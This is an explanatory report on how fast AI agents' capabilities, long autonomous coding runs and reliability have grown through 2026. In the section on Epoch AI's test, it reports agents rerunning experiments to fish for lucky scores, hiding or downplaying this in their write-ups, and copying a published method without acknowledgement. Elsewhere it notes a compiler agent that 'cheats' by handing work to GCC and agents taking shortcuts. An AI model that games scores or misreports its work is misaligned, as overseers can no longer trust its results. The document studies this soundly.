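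*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post by an outside analyst, repeated METR's analysis but treated the human completion times as uncertain. METR ignores failed human attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, and including those attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the differences between METR's testers could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the human times are too long by the same factor, so is every horizon, and the growth rate stays the same.

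The growth rate would change if the error varied with task length. For example, METR might have found stronger programmers for its harder tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

### Is an hour always worth the same?

Comparing growth rates also treats going from 3 minutes to 30 as equal to going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, since both are tenfold increases. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks by comparing each task's estimated difficulty for 26 AI models with the time people needed. Difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30, then climbs steadily again. Models could therefore cross that range with little improvement, so growth in the years when they did may overstate their progress.

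The leading models had passed the 30-minute mark well before November 2025, so this criticism doesn't undermine the gains since then. If anything, each doubling since then represents more progress than the earlier ones did. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. They recommend publishing how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for AI alongside the horizons, especially as METR adds longer tasks.

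The philosopher Toby Ord had suggested that agents run the same risk of failing for every minute a task would take a human, then concluded from later curve fits that the risk declines as a task goes on. Zhao proves that it's impossible to tell from the curves whether it does. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard, and each kind has its own constant failure rate. As tasks get longer, agents soon fail nearly all the hard ones, while their success on the easy ones declines slowly. The combined curve flattens out, as it would if the risk declined during each task, even though the risk is constant.

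Zhao gave two openly available models a made-up job, then a version with twice as many steps, and scored only the opening steps that both versions shared. In all four experiments, the models did worse on those steps in the longer version. A good part of the drop came from the longer lists in the prompt. The tasks were artificial, not software projects, but the results suggest that even the first steps of a month's work could be harder than the same steps done separately.

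### The November 2026 figures

METR replaced its outdated test in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports 50% horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year, so the slowdown forecast in *METR Time Horizons* had not yet appeared.

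The 3.6-month estimate is a better guide to the trend than a comparison of the 27 hours with Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February. That comparison would suggest just over one doubling in nine months, but the two figures come from different tasks, and changing the tasks had already changed GPT-5's result by 55%.

The new evaluation also included tasks that call for judgement, and models did worse on them. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

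### Do the horizons hold for real work?

In OpenAI's data on its own researchers, agents succeeded on 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, which puts their 50% horizon on this work at roughly two or three hours. METR's highest figure is about ten times as long. The comparison is rough, because METR's top model may not be OpenAI's and researchers choose what to delegate, but the gap is still large enough to matter.

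*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds an even bigger gap at 80% success. Naam, a technology writer, converts recent models' scores on an index of many benchmarks into METR-style horizons. These horizons are 33 times as long as the one he calculates from OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the one he calculates from Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

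The 80% figure is a harsh test for this kind of data because some of the tasks people hand over are probably impossible or badly explained, an objection Naam discusses in an addendum. If that applies to 15% of the tasks, an agent has to complete about 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, so its measured 80% horizon would be much shorter than its 80% horizon on those others alone. METR removes such flawed tasks from its own set when it finds them.

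OpenAI's published rates show faster growth at lower levels of success. In March its agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks, and in October they completed 35% of tasks twice as long. So the task length at which they had a given chance of success more than doubled in seven months. Allowing for how steeply success fell with length in each month, that length doubled about twice, or once every three to four months. This is close to METR's rate, though changes in what researchers delegated could have affected OpenAI's figures. On this evidence, METR's chart greatly overstates the length of real tasks that agents can do, but not necessarily how fast that length is growing.

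### Extending the trend

If the November trend continues, the 50% horizon will reach *L* hours in 3.6 × log₂(*L*/27) months. A work month of 167 hours is about 2.6 doublings away, and a work year of 2,000 hours is about 6.2. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends METR's trend to the same milestones and warns that the dates are not a forecast of when AI will replace products. The table gives the dates under METR's figures and under some less favourable assumptions, counting from 20 November 2026.

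| Assumption | Work month (167 h) | Work year (2,000 h) |
|---|---|---|
| 27 hours now, doubling every 3.6 months | 9–10 months: September 2027 | 22 months: October 2028 |
| True horizon 2.3 times shorter | 14 months: January 2028 | 27 months: February 2029 |
| Horizon 10 times shorter | 21 months: September 2028 | 34 months: September 2029 |
| Horizon 10 times shorter, doubling every 196 days | 38 months: January 2030 | 61 months: January 2032 |

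The time horizon is roughly ten times shorter on OpenAI's research tasks than on METR's tasks. For Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, it is also roughly ten times shorter at 80% success than at 50%. Applying both reductions would make the horizon 100 times shorter and delay the forecast by another year at the current pace. Even then, the horizon would reach one work year in 2030.

If agents' time horizon doesn't reach a work year until October 2035, ten years after Karpathy's interview, its doubling time would have to lengthen to about 17 months starting from METR's 27 hours, or about 11 months starting from a tenth of that. Horizons have not grown that slowly in any period METR has measured, so uncertainty about today's horizon is not enough to support the decade forecast.

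The forecast could still be right if the trend stops, or if finishing longer benchmark tasks doesn't make an agent more like an employee. Growth in horizons depends on continued increases in computing power and on better methods, neither of which is guaranteed. It would also have to extend to work that no program can score, where METR found models weakest. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's tasks in November, and that none met the standard it expects of an employee. Finishing only half of all month-long assignments would also be a poor record for an intern, and an employer might prefer someone who reliably finishes a day's work.

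The meaning of a very long horizon is also unclear. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people or agents could do them in parallel. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, points out that most large software projects can partly be split up this way. An hour of debugging is almost impossible to divide among several people, but a team can split up a month's work and nearly always splits up a year's. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could act as managers and divide a big project among the rest. Agents might then reach a horizon of one work year long before the trend implies.

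Cotra doubts that this will fully work. People on a project benefit from understanding the whole of it, and dividing six months of work cleanly enough for workers without that understanding might itself take two months. So for projects longer than a few weeks, total hours could overstate or understate the difficulty, depending on how well the work divides.

### How forecasters changed their dates

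On 14 January 2026 Cotra predicted that the best model at the end of the year would have a 50% horizon of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. Three weeks later Anthropic released Opus 4.6. She didn't take METR's 12-hour estimate for the model literally, but it had at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than 8 hours, and it solved 4 of them reliably. On 5 March, seven weeks after making the forecast, she wrote that it already felt much too conservative and raised her guess for December to more than 100 hours.

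METR's November figure of 27 hours is much closer to the January forecast than to the correction, which is a reason to be cautious about revising a forecast sharply after one noisy result. It doesn't prove the correction wrong, because Cotra was guessing how agents would do on tasks like those in the old test, and she doubted that METR could create enough of them to measure this.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, had pushed its forecast dates later before moving them earlier again. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expected the fastest progress, gave even odds that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. The group defines this as AI so capable that a company would rather use it with no human researchers than employ the world's best researchers without AI. On 10 November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines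 Update* that they all now expected it in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They put the chance that AI capable of automating all white-collar work would arrive before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

Their main reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic, not the time-horizon chart. They calculated from it that AI was progressing at 1.7 times the historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such an acceleration by November. They then projected the new figures forward in several ways. Extending Anthropic's published levels of automation gave late 2027, and extending its staff's self-reported productivity gave mid-2028. Their full model gave February 2027 when they used only the runs that matched the 1.7 rate.

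Most of these methods start from the same assessment or from Anthropic's statements about itself, so they don't provide independent confirmation. METR also wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and the low end of its range for the total acceleration was 1.3. At that value, the part due to AI would be well below 1.7, and the February 2027 date would come from the wrong set of runs.

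## What did the long autonomous runs produce?

METR's enlarged test had no task that would take a person more than 30 hours. From November 2025, OpenAI, Cursor and Anthropic published accounts of agents working on far bigger projects, including a web browser and a compiler. The companies chose which runs to publish, so we can't tell from these accounts how often such attempts succeed. But much of the code is public, so outsiders could check whether it worked.

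### One agent working for a day

When OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it said the model had worked on tasks for more than 24 hours in internal evaluations and would "ultimately deliver a successful result". It did not describe those tasks or give the number of attempts, the share that succeeded or the cost, and the running time proves little without those details. The only example it gave was a trimmed and sped-up video of the model reorganizing the code of the Codex command-line program.

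Choi's 25-hour run, published in February 2026, is much better documented. Choi gave GPT-5.3-Codex a specification for a design tool (a program for laying out an app's screens) and full access to an empty project. The agent used about 13 million tokens and wrote about 30,000 lines of code, or 1,200 an hour. Users of the finished tool can draw and edit shapes, text and charts, comment on a design, go back to earlier versions and export the result as code for a website.

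Choi calls the tool "real and testable", though not perfect or ready for production. The agent had to pass automatic checks at every milestone, which is good evidence that the parts fitted together. Those checks don't show whether a designer would want to use the tool, and Choi reports no trial with designers. Some features may also do less than their names suggest. For example, the live collaboration synchronizes edits between browser tabs, which is easier than synchronizing them between people on different computers.

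### Cursor's browser

In January 2026, Lin reported in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that Cursor, the company behind the code editor in METR's first trial, had run hundreds of agents for close to a week to build a web browser from scratch. The agents had written over a million lines of code.

The difficulty was getting so many agents to work together. At first every agent had equal status and claimed tasks in a shared file, which it locked while making changes. Agents held the locks too long or forgot to release them, and twenty agents got through only as much work as two or three. When Lin removed the locks, the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. The arrangement that worked had separate roles:

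1. Planners explore the code and create tasks. They can start further planners for particular areas.
2. Each worker takes one task, finishes it and adds the result to the shared code, without coordinating with other workers.
3. At the end of a cycle, a judge agent determines whether to continue, and the next cycle starts fresh.

Lin told Willison in *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (2026) that about 2,000 agents ran at once at the peak. Once a run started, people could stop it but not steer it.

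Most of the agents used GPT-5.2. Lin found that Claude Opus 4.5 tended to stop early and take shortcuts, although many programmers gave that model most of the credit for the change in November. Lin and the programmers could both be right, since a programmer can tell an agent to continue when it stops early, but nobody is there to do that in an unattended run.

### Did the browser work?

Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, announced, "We built a browser with GPT-5.2 in Cursor", and said that it "kind of works". According to the column *Cursor is better at marketing than coding*, he described a custom JavaScript engine and a from-scratch rendering engine, the part of a browser that turns a page's code into an image.

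Two days after Lin's post, the programmer embedding-shapes tried to compile the browser and got 34 errors. They also checked the last 100 commits and found none that compiled cleanly. Cursor had not published build instructions or identified a working version. In *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, embedding-shapes (2026) concluded that the browser had seemingly never compiled.

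That conclusion probably went too far. Within days Cursor had added instructions, and Willison built the browser and ran it. In his notes, reposted as Conffab's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026), the Google homepage looks mostly correct, but its buttons have the wrong style and there is a huge plus icon beside one of them. In the interview a few days later, Lin loaded Wikipedia and CNN, and Willison found both usable, if a little slow.

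Lin said he had allowed temporary errors on purpose. If every commit had to compile, the agents would constantly wait for one another, so he let them break code that other agents would repair a few commits later. He said the error rate stayed stable. His account is compatible with the critic's finding, because at thousands of commits an hour, 100 commits cover only a few minutes. With so many agents making changes, some part of the code could be broken almost all the time.

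Even if this defence is accepted, a program that is always close to working cannot be used until someone stops the changes and fixes the remaining errors. It is unclear whether agents or people did this before Willison's test, so agents alone may not have produced the version he ran.

The agents also borrowed more code than "from scratch" suggests. They used existing libraries to draw graphics (Skia) and arrange letters into text (HarfBuzz), which is ordinary, but they also used Taffy to calculate two of the main kinds of page layout, a central part of a rendering engine. Lin admitted that the agents perhaps should have written some of this themselves, and said he had never specified which parts they could borrow.

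One agent added an existing JavaScript engine, QuickJS, because other agents hadn't finished the custom one. Willison compares this to an engineer who gets tired of waiting for another team. At the time of the interview, JavaScript was turned off in the browser, so most modern web apps would not have worked.

Cursor's own engineers did not present the browser as a usable product. Jonas Nelle told Goldman (2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*) that he "wouldn't download it and delete Chrome today". Goldman also describes it as buggy, incomplete and expensive to make. The agents produced a partial browser that displayed real pages, but Cursor's announcement made it sound more finished and more original than it was.

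Two less famous experiments in Lin's post are closer to what a company would pay for. In one, agents moved Cursor's product from one web framework to another, adding 266,000 lines and removing 193,000 over more than three weeks. The result passed the early checks but needed careful review. In the other, an agent made video rendering in a forthcoming product 25 times faster, and Cursor merged the code. In both tasks, the new code could be compared with an existing program.

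### A smaller browser in reply

The critic then built a browser too, and described the rules on Hacker News under the name embedding-shape: three days, no third-party libraries except those that came with the operating system, and support for Windows, macOS and Linux. One Codex agent running GPT-5.2 wrote about 20,000 lines of code. Roughly 14,000 were for the engine and its Linux support, and the rest supported the other two systems.

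In *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, Willison (2026) used his own blog to test a browser that one person built with one agent. Everything was in the right place, though one image was missing, and he found the code quite readable. He puts Cursor's browser at about 1.6 million lines, or 80 times as many as this one.

Cursor's agents attempted much more of what a browser does, including a JavaScript engine, and they worked without guidance. An experienced engineer directed the small browser's agent for three days. Still, Willison had thought that a project like this needed a sophisticated system of many agents, and it evidently didn't, at least for displaying simple pages. In a Hacker News reply, he said he was still waiting for concrete evidence that swarms of agents are worthwhile.

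The small browser is better evidence that agents are useful tools than that they can work independently, because a few days of one person's judgement seems to have replaced a very large amount of computing.

### Anthropic's C compiler

In February 2026 Anthropic published Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, which describes a run with a much stricter test of success. Carlini had 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler, which translates code in the programming language C into instructions a processor can execute. The run took two weeks, used about 2.1 billion tokens and cost just under $20,000.

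A very simple harness ran each agent in a loop, starting a new session whenever the last one ended. An agent claimed a task by creating a small text file, did the work, merged it with the others' changes, and then deleted the file. This resembled the locking that had failed at Cursor, but it worked well enough for 16 agents.

The two-week project was split into nearly 2,000 sessions, so the average session lasted under three hours even if all 16 agents ran the whole time. Each session began with no memory of earlier ones, and the agent had to work out where the project stood from progress notes and the code. These files, along with the tests, kept the work continuous from one session to the next.

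The agents produced a compiler made up of 100,000 lines of Rust. It could build version 6.9 of Linux, the operating-system kernel, for three kinds of processor, as well as the database PostgreSQL and the video software FFmpeg. It also passed 99% of the tests in most of the standard compiler test suites. Compiling Linux correctly is hard to do by luck, because one wrong instruction among millions can stop it from starting.

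Carlini had given the same project to earlier Claude models, which makes it a rough test of progress. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 was the first whose compiler passed large test suites, but that compiler could not compile any large real project. Opus 4.6, released about ten weeks later, produced one that could compile Linux. Carlini was also improving the harness, so the newer model may not account for all of the progress.

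### How much did Carlini help?

Carlini wrote none of the compiler himself, but says he put most of his effort into the tests and the surrounding software. He watched for the agents' mistakes and designed new tests to catch them. When agents began breaking old features every time they added a new one, he introduced stricter checks on each change. The headline of InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) also qualifies the claim that the agents worked without human help.

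His most important intervention came when the agents got stuck on Linux. A test suite has hundreds of separate tests, so each agent could repair a different failure. Linux is one huge program, and all 16 agents kept finding the same bug, fixing it and overwriting one another's work. Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler that was known to work:

1. The test software compiles most of Linux's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler.
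2. If the resulting system works, the new compiler handled its share correctly.
3. If it fails, the software gives some of the suspect files back to GCC and tries again, which narrows down where the fault is.
4. Different agents get different selections, so they find different bugs and can work in parallel again.

An experienced engineer might well have this idea, and in this project it came from Carlini. Without it, the agents might have ended their two weeks with 16 copies of the same repair.

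Carlini also reports the compiler's shortcomings. Its version of the code that starts Linux on ordinary PCs came to more than 60 kilobytes, and the limit is 32. The compiler hands that part to GCC, and Carlini says Claude "simply cheats here". The demonstration also used GCC's tools for the last steps of producing a program. Even with all its optimizations turned on, the new compiler generated slower code than GCC does with none. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems but only partly succeeded, because new features and fixes often broke what already worked.

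Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) highlights his argument in the review that AI coding automates implementation, which makes design and stewardship more important.

### What the projects had in common

The table compares the four documented projects. The last column lists what the agents, or the person directing them, could check the work against.

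| Project | Model | Agents and time | Tokens or cost | Lines of code | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design tool | GPT-5.3-Codex | 1 agent, 25 hours | About 13 million tokens | 30,000 | Written specification, tests at each milestone |
| Cursor's browser | Mostly GPT-5.2 | Up to about 2,000 agents, nearly a week | "Trillions" of tokens | Over 1 million | Web standards, reference images, the Rust compiler |
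| Small browser | GPT-5.2 | 1 agent directed by 1 person, 3 days | – | 20,000 | Requirements file, the person's judgement |
| C compiler | Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 agents, 2 weeks | 2.1 billion tokens, just under $20,000 | 100,000 | Compiler test suites, GCC |

The runs differed greatly in cost. At the compiler run's average price per token, a trillion tokens would cost about $9 million, although Cursor probably paid a different rate. The small browser shows that line count is a poor measure of what that money bought.

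Browsers and compilers have unusually detailed public standards, which define what a web page should look like and what a C program should do. Cursor put copies of the web standards in the project for its agents to read. Both kinds of software also have large collections of existing tests. Willison (2026), in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, had called such tests "the cheat code" for building a browser with AI.

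The models had very probably seen many examples of similar programs too. Carlini's agents had no internet access, but the source code of GCC and other open-source compilers has been public for decades and is an obvious candidate for training data. Choi's design tool had no official standard or ready-made tests, but Choi supplied a detailed specification, and design tools are a familiar kind of program.

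With these advantages, an agent always has something to do next. It can run the tests, choose a failure, repair it and run them again. Keeping this up for thousands of sessions without ruining the code is a real achievement, and it is strong evidence of the persistence Karpathy meant when he credited the newer models with coherence and tenacity.

The long runs are weaker evidence of judgement, because other people had already made most of the decisions about what to build and what counts as correct. The agents did worse where nobody had made those decisions. Lin didn't specify which parts of the browser the agents should write themselves, and they used existing code for a central one. Carlini's tests mostly checked whether compiled programs worked, and the agents' compiler was much better at producing working programs than fast ones, even though he had assigned an agent to work on speed.

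The agents made some choices of their own. Cursor's planners divided the work of building a browser into thousands of tasks that rarely conflicted, which is a large part of what a technical manager does. The agents also had to decide how to organize a million lines of code, which public standards don't determine. But none of these projects tested whether agents can handle a vague request from someone who doesn't know exactly what they want, as interns often must.

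For comparison, Codex wrote every line of a new OpenAI product, about a million in all, in what OpenAI estimates was a tenth of the time that writing by hand would have taken. OpenAI sums up the arrangement as "Humans steer. Agents execute." People had to supply the direction because there was no public standard to follow.

### Autoresearch

In March 2026 Karpathy ran the closest thing to a retest of his October complaint. He had found agents "net unhelpful" when he was writing nanochat. Now he let an agent experiment on a simplified version of nanochat by itself, in a project he called autoresearch. As Karpathy (2026) explains in its description, the person no longer edits the code and only writes the instructions:

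1. A text file tells the agent what to try, what it must not change and when to stop.
2. The agent edits the training code, a single file of about 630 lines.
3. It trains a small model for exactly five minutes.
4. It checks one score for the trained model. If the score has improved, the change stays, and otherwise the agent discards it.
5. The agent uses what it has learned to choose the next experiment.

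The fixed five-minute training time makes the experiments comparable. If a change helps the model learn more from each example but makes training much slower, the model will train on fewer examples in that time and may perform worse overall.

*The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran about 700 experiments over two days and found 20 improvements. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model, which trained 11% faster. The time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, according to the software vendor Verdent.

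The test on a larger model matters because anyone who runs hundreds of experiments will find some apparent improvements by luck. If, for illustration, 1% of useless changes scored better by chance, 700 experiments would produce about seven false discoveries. Lucky results would mostly disappear in a new setting, but an 11% gain remained. Some of the 20 changes may still not have helped.

Some critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, a family of methods that companies have used for years to search automatically for better model designs. Karpathy answered that his agent was far more powerful because it could write any code, learn from earlier experiments and search the internet. AutoML systems mostly rely on random variation or evolutionary algorithms to pick the next change. The approaches do differ, but both need a score that a computer can calculate quickly.

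Tobias Lütke of Shopify tried autoresearch on a model trained on company data and reported a 19% gain after 37 experiments in one night. Karpathy expects all the leading laboratories to adopt the method and says applying it to their far larger programs is "just engineering".

### Does autoresearch answer the October complaint?

The result addresses only part of Karpathy's October criticism of agents. He had doubted that they could contribute much to AI research. He would hardly have called this one net unhelpful, since it improved code that he had written himself and knew better than anyone, while he did something else.

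But the simplified program runs on a single graphics processor, so it leaves out the routine that agents had kept trying to replace, which synchronizes eight processors.

The standard for success was also different. In October Karpathy wanted code that followed his design, and he had to read and clean up whatever the agents wrote. In autoresearch only about 3% of the experiments led to a change worth keeping. That rate would be maddening if Karpathy had to review every attempt, but here the computer rejected the failures, and each took five minutes of training. Needless error handling or an outdated function would not hurt the score unless it slowed the training down.

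Tuning against a score therefore tolerates far more mistakes than writing unfamiliar code does. Nearly every attempt can fail, as long as the agent occasionally succeeds and the test identifies the successes. The models that could not simplify microGPT for Karpathy had no such test, because no score measures whether code has become simpler in the way its author wants.

Agents can also improve a score without a new idea. In August 2026 the AI company Prime Intellect had many models try to break a speed record for training, without internet access. The models differed greatly in how well they chose experiments and handled noisy results, but no run produced a fundamentally new method, and every winning technique resembled one already in the research literature.

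### Epoch AI's test of invention

Epoch AI tested directly whether agents could invent a method. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe giving GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a training method to improve on. The researchers compared the agents' results with the gain from a method people had published in January, which neither model had seen.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced the human method, which addresses a weakness of reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. A failed attempt normally earns a single low score, which doesn't show which of a thousand steps was wrong. The computer often produces more informative feedback, such as an error message. The method shows the model that feedback and has it reassess its attempt. Training then moves the model towards the choices it would have made if it had known about the error.

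Each agent had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. It had to think of an idea, program it, run the experiments and interpret the results. On a generous reading, Sol's best method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But it also made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch AI compared results after similar amounts of training time. Even that gain seems to have come from existing techniques. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

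Both agents also made their results look better than they were by rerunning nearly identical experiments until random variation produced a higher score. In its transcript, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its own reruns out. Karpathy had used a larger model to check for this kind of luck, but the agents exploited it. A researcher who delegated this work would have had to check every result.

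Newer models had an easier job, because their training data probably included the human method. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly copying this method, but the write-up did not acknowledge that. Claude Fable 5.1 started to build the method and gave up after several bad results. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result, so coming up with the idea was only part of the difficulty.

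The test covers only one invention, and a published success is a demanding comparison because most ideas that human researchers try never lead to a paper. A good researcher given the same problem and computing budget might also have failed, and Epoch AI did not test that. The agents fell short of the best human result, but how they compare with a typical researcher or an intern is unknown.

CRUX, an evaluation project at Princeton, tested agents against less exceptional research. It gave them the questions behind two unpublished projects, and the people who had worked on those projects judged the resulting papers. The agents handled the engineering, but the judges clearly rejected both papers, according to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026). A second model in a different harness failed in the same ways.

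## How dependable did the agents become?

The companies that published long runs did not say how many similar runs had failed. Anyone who delegates work every day needs that number, and also needs to know whether the failures are predictable. If an agent with a 60% success rate always completes the same 60 tasks in every 100, its users soon learn what to give it. If it has a 60% chance on every task, they have to check everything.

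Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, separate four properties that an average hides. The researchers, who work at Princeton, took them from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- Consistency: the agent gets the same result when it repeats a task under the same conditions.
- Robustness: it copes with a failed tool, a changed data format or a reworded request.
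- Predictability: its stated confidence shows when it is likely to be wrong.
- Safety: it keeps to its rules, and when it breaks one, it does little damage.

The researchers measure consistency by running each task several times. A task on which the agent succeeds a fraction *p* of the time scores (2*p* − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. The agent that always completes the same 60 tasks and always fails the rest scores 1, while the agent with a 60% chance on every task scores 0.04. Consistent failure counts as much as consistent success, so an agent that fails every task every time also scores 1.

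### How errors compound

A job of *n* independent steps, each with probability *p* of success, succeeds with probability *pⁿ*, so a job of 100 steps at 99% each succeeds about 37% of the time. To have the same chance, a job ten times as long needs a success rate of about 99.9% per step.

Real agents can do better than this because they catch and fix some of their mistakes. If an agent gets 1% of steps wrong, but tests expose nine-tenths of those errors and the agent fixes them, only 0.1% of steps stay wrong and the job succeeds 90% of the time. Good tests can thus add a nine of reliability, from 99% to 99.9% of steps correct, without any improvement in the model. This helps explain how the agents that wrote Anthropic's C compiler kept going for nearly 2,000 sessions.

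Code can pass its tests and still contain errors. The agent that matched MenuGen's payments by email address could easily have written a test in which the customer used one address for everything, and its code would have passed.

Mistakes also tend to cluster in particular jobs. An agent that misunderstands 1% of its 100-step jobs completely and does the rest perfectly gets 99% of steps right and finishes 99% of its jobs, compared with 37% if the same error rate applied independently to each step. When METR ran the same task repeatedly, the runs usually ended the same way, which suggests that real failures cluster to some extent.

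### How the Princeton researchers measured reliability

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions, each with one correct answer, that require browsing the web, working with files and reasoning through several steps. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline, talking to a simulated customer and changing bookings or issuing refunds. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24.

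Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions in five ways, gave tools a 20% chance of failing, and changed the names and formats that the tools used. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was. Another language model, GPT-4o, then checked the records for broken rules, such as a wrong refund or a skipped identity check.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Safety is separate because a rare disaster would disappear in an average.

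The table shows τ-bench scores for three of the models, taken from the study's online dashboard (Princeton University, *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*).

| Measure | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
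| Consistency | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Predictability | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Tasks with no broken rule | 36% | 95% | 94% |

Claude 3 Haiku was a small, cheap model from early 2024, so the table exaggerates how much the best models had improved. The researchers also ran GPT-5.2 at medium reasoning effort, so part of GPT-5.5's lead over the version shown here may come from longer reasoning.

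### Did reliability rise as fast as accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in capability brought only small improvements in reliability. The raw scores clearly support this. Between Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5, average success on τ-bench rose by 59 percentage points and reliability by 19.

But Haiku already had a reliability score of 0.70, so it had much less room to improve. The failure rate fell by 74% and the shortfall in reliability by a little over 60%, so by this measure reliability on τ-bench improved nearly as much as the success rate.

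Reliability did not keep up with accuracy on GAIA. In Princeton University's *Benchmark*, the GAIA results table, the least accurate agent answers 12.9% of questions correctly and has a reliability of 0.69, while the most accurate answers 79.2% correctly and has a reliability of 0.84. The most accurate agent's failure rate is 76% lower, but its shortfall from perfect reliability is only about 50% lower. GPT-5.5 is less reliable than a much less accurate agent. According to Princeton University's *Agent*, GPT-5.5 answers 62.8% correctly with a reliability of 0.79, while an agent that answers only 25.7% correctly has a reliability of 0.82.

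Part of the improvement on τ-bench also reflects higher accuracy. Most of the gain came from predictability, which the researchers score as one minus the average squared difference between the agent's confidence and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). An agent that always claims to be 100% certain gets a score equal to its success rate. All the agents were severely overconfident on τ-bench, so their predictability would have risen with their accuracy even if they had become no better at predicting their own failures.

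Consistency is closer to what most people mean by dependable, and it improved much less. GPT-5.5 scored 0.83 for consistency on τ-bench, which implies that it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on roughly five to seven out of 26 tasks. It scored 0.60 on GAIA, so its results were mixed on between 40% and 60% of the questions. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to attempt a task.

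These figures have changed since the study first appeared. The February 2026 draft covered 14 models, and *New Paper*, a post about it by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, put consistency of results at 30% to 75%. Readers then found a mistake in the draft's calculation. The range in the current GAIA table is 58% to 84%, so the draft probably made agents look less consistent than they were. The main conclusion still held after the correction and with the newer models.

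### Do agents know when they are wrong?

An agent that fails one time in five is much easier to use if its confidence indicates which results to check. The researchers measure this by pairing each success with each failure and counting how often the agent's confidence was higher for the success. Random guessing would score 0.5. On GAIA, the most accurate agent scored 0.57, so its confidence was nearly useless for deciding which answers to check.

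Newer models are better at estimating how often they succeed overall, but that is a different skill from identifying which results are bad. A model that succeeds on 80% of tasks and reports 80% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence reports don't help anyone find the bad results.

Agents handled broken tools well but reworded questions less well. On GAIA, the most sensitive agent lost about a third of its accuracy when researchers reworded the questions, though several others lost almost none.

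The agents improved most at following rules. Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule on 64% of τ-bench tasks and GPT-5.5 on 6%. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. An agent handling 10,000 such calls a day for an airline would still break a rule in about 640 of them, although most violations were not severe.

Neither benchmark tests software engineering, and the researchers used their own simple harnesses instead of Claude Code or Codex. The choice of harness could matter a lot, since Princeton University's *HAL*, a leaderboard for agents, reports that Opus 4.5 did much better on the CORE-Bench test when it ran in Claude Code. The study is therefore better evidence about customer service and web research than about the coding agents that Karpathy praised.

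Tests on office workflows also show a gap. In Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*, GPT-5.5 did best of 18 models, completing 52% of routine business tasks on all five attempts and about 60% under the most generous scoring. If it had an independent 60% chance on each attempt at every task, it would succeed all five times on only 8% of tasks. Its failures were therefore mostly concentrated in particular tasks, which a company could learn to identify and leave to people.

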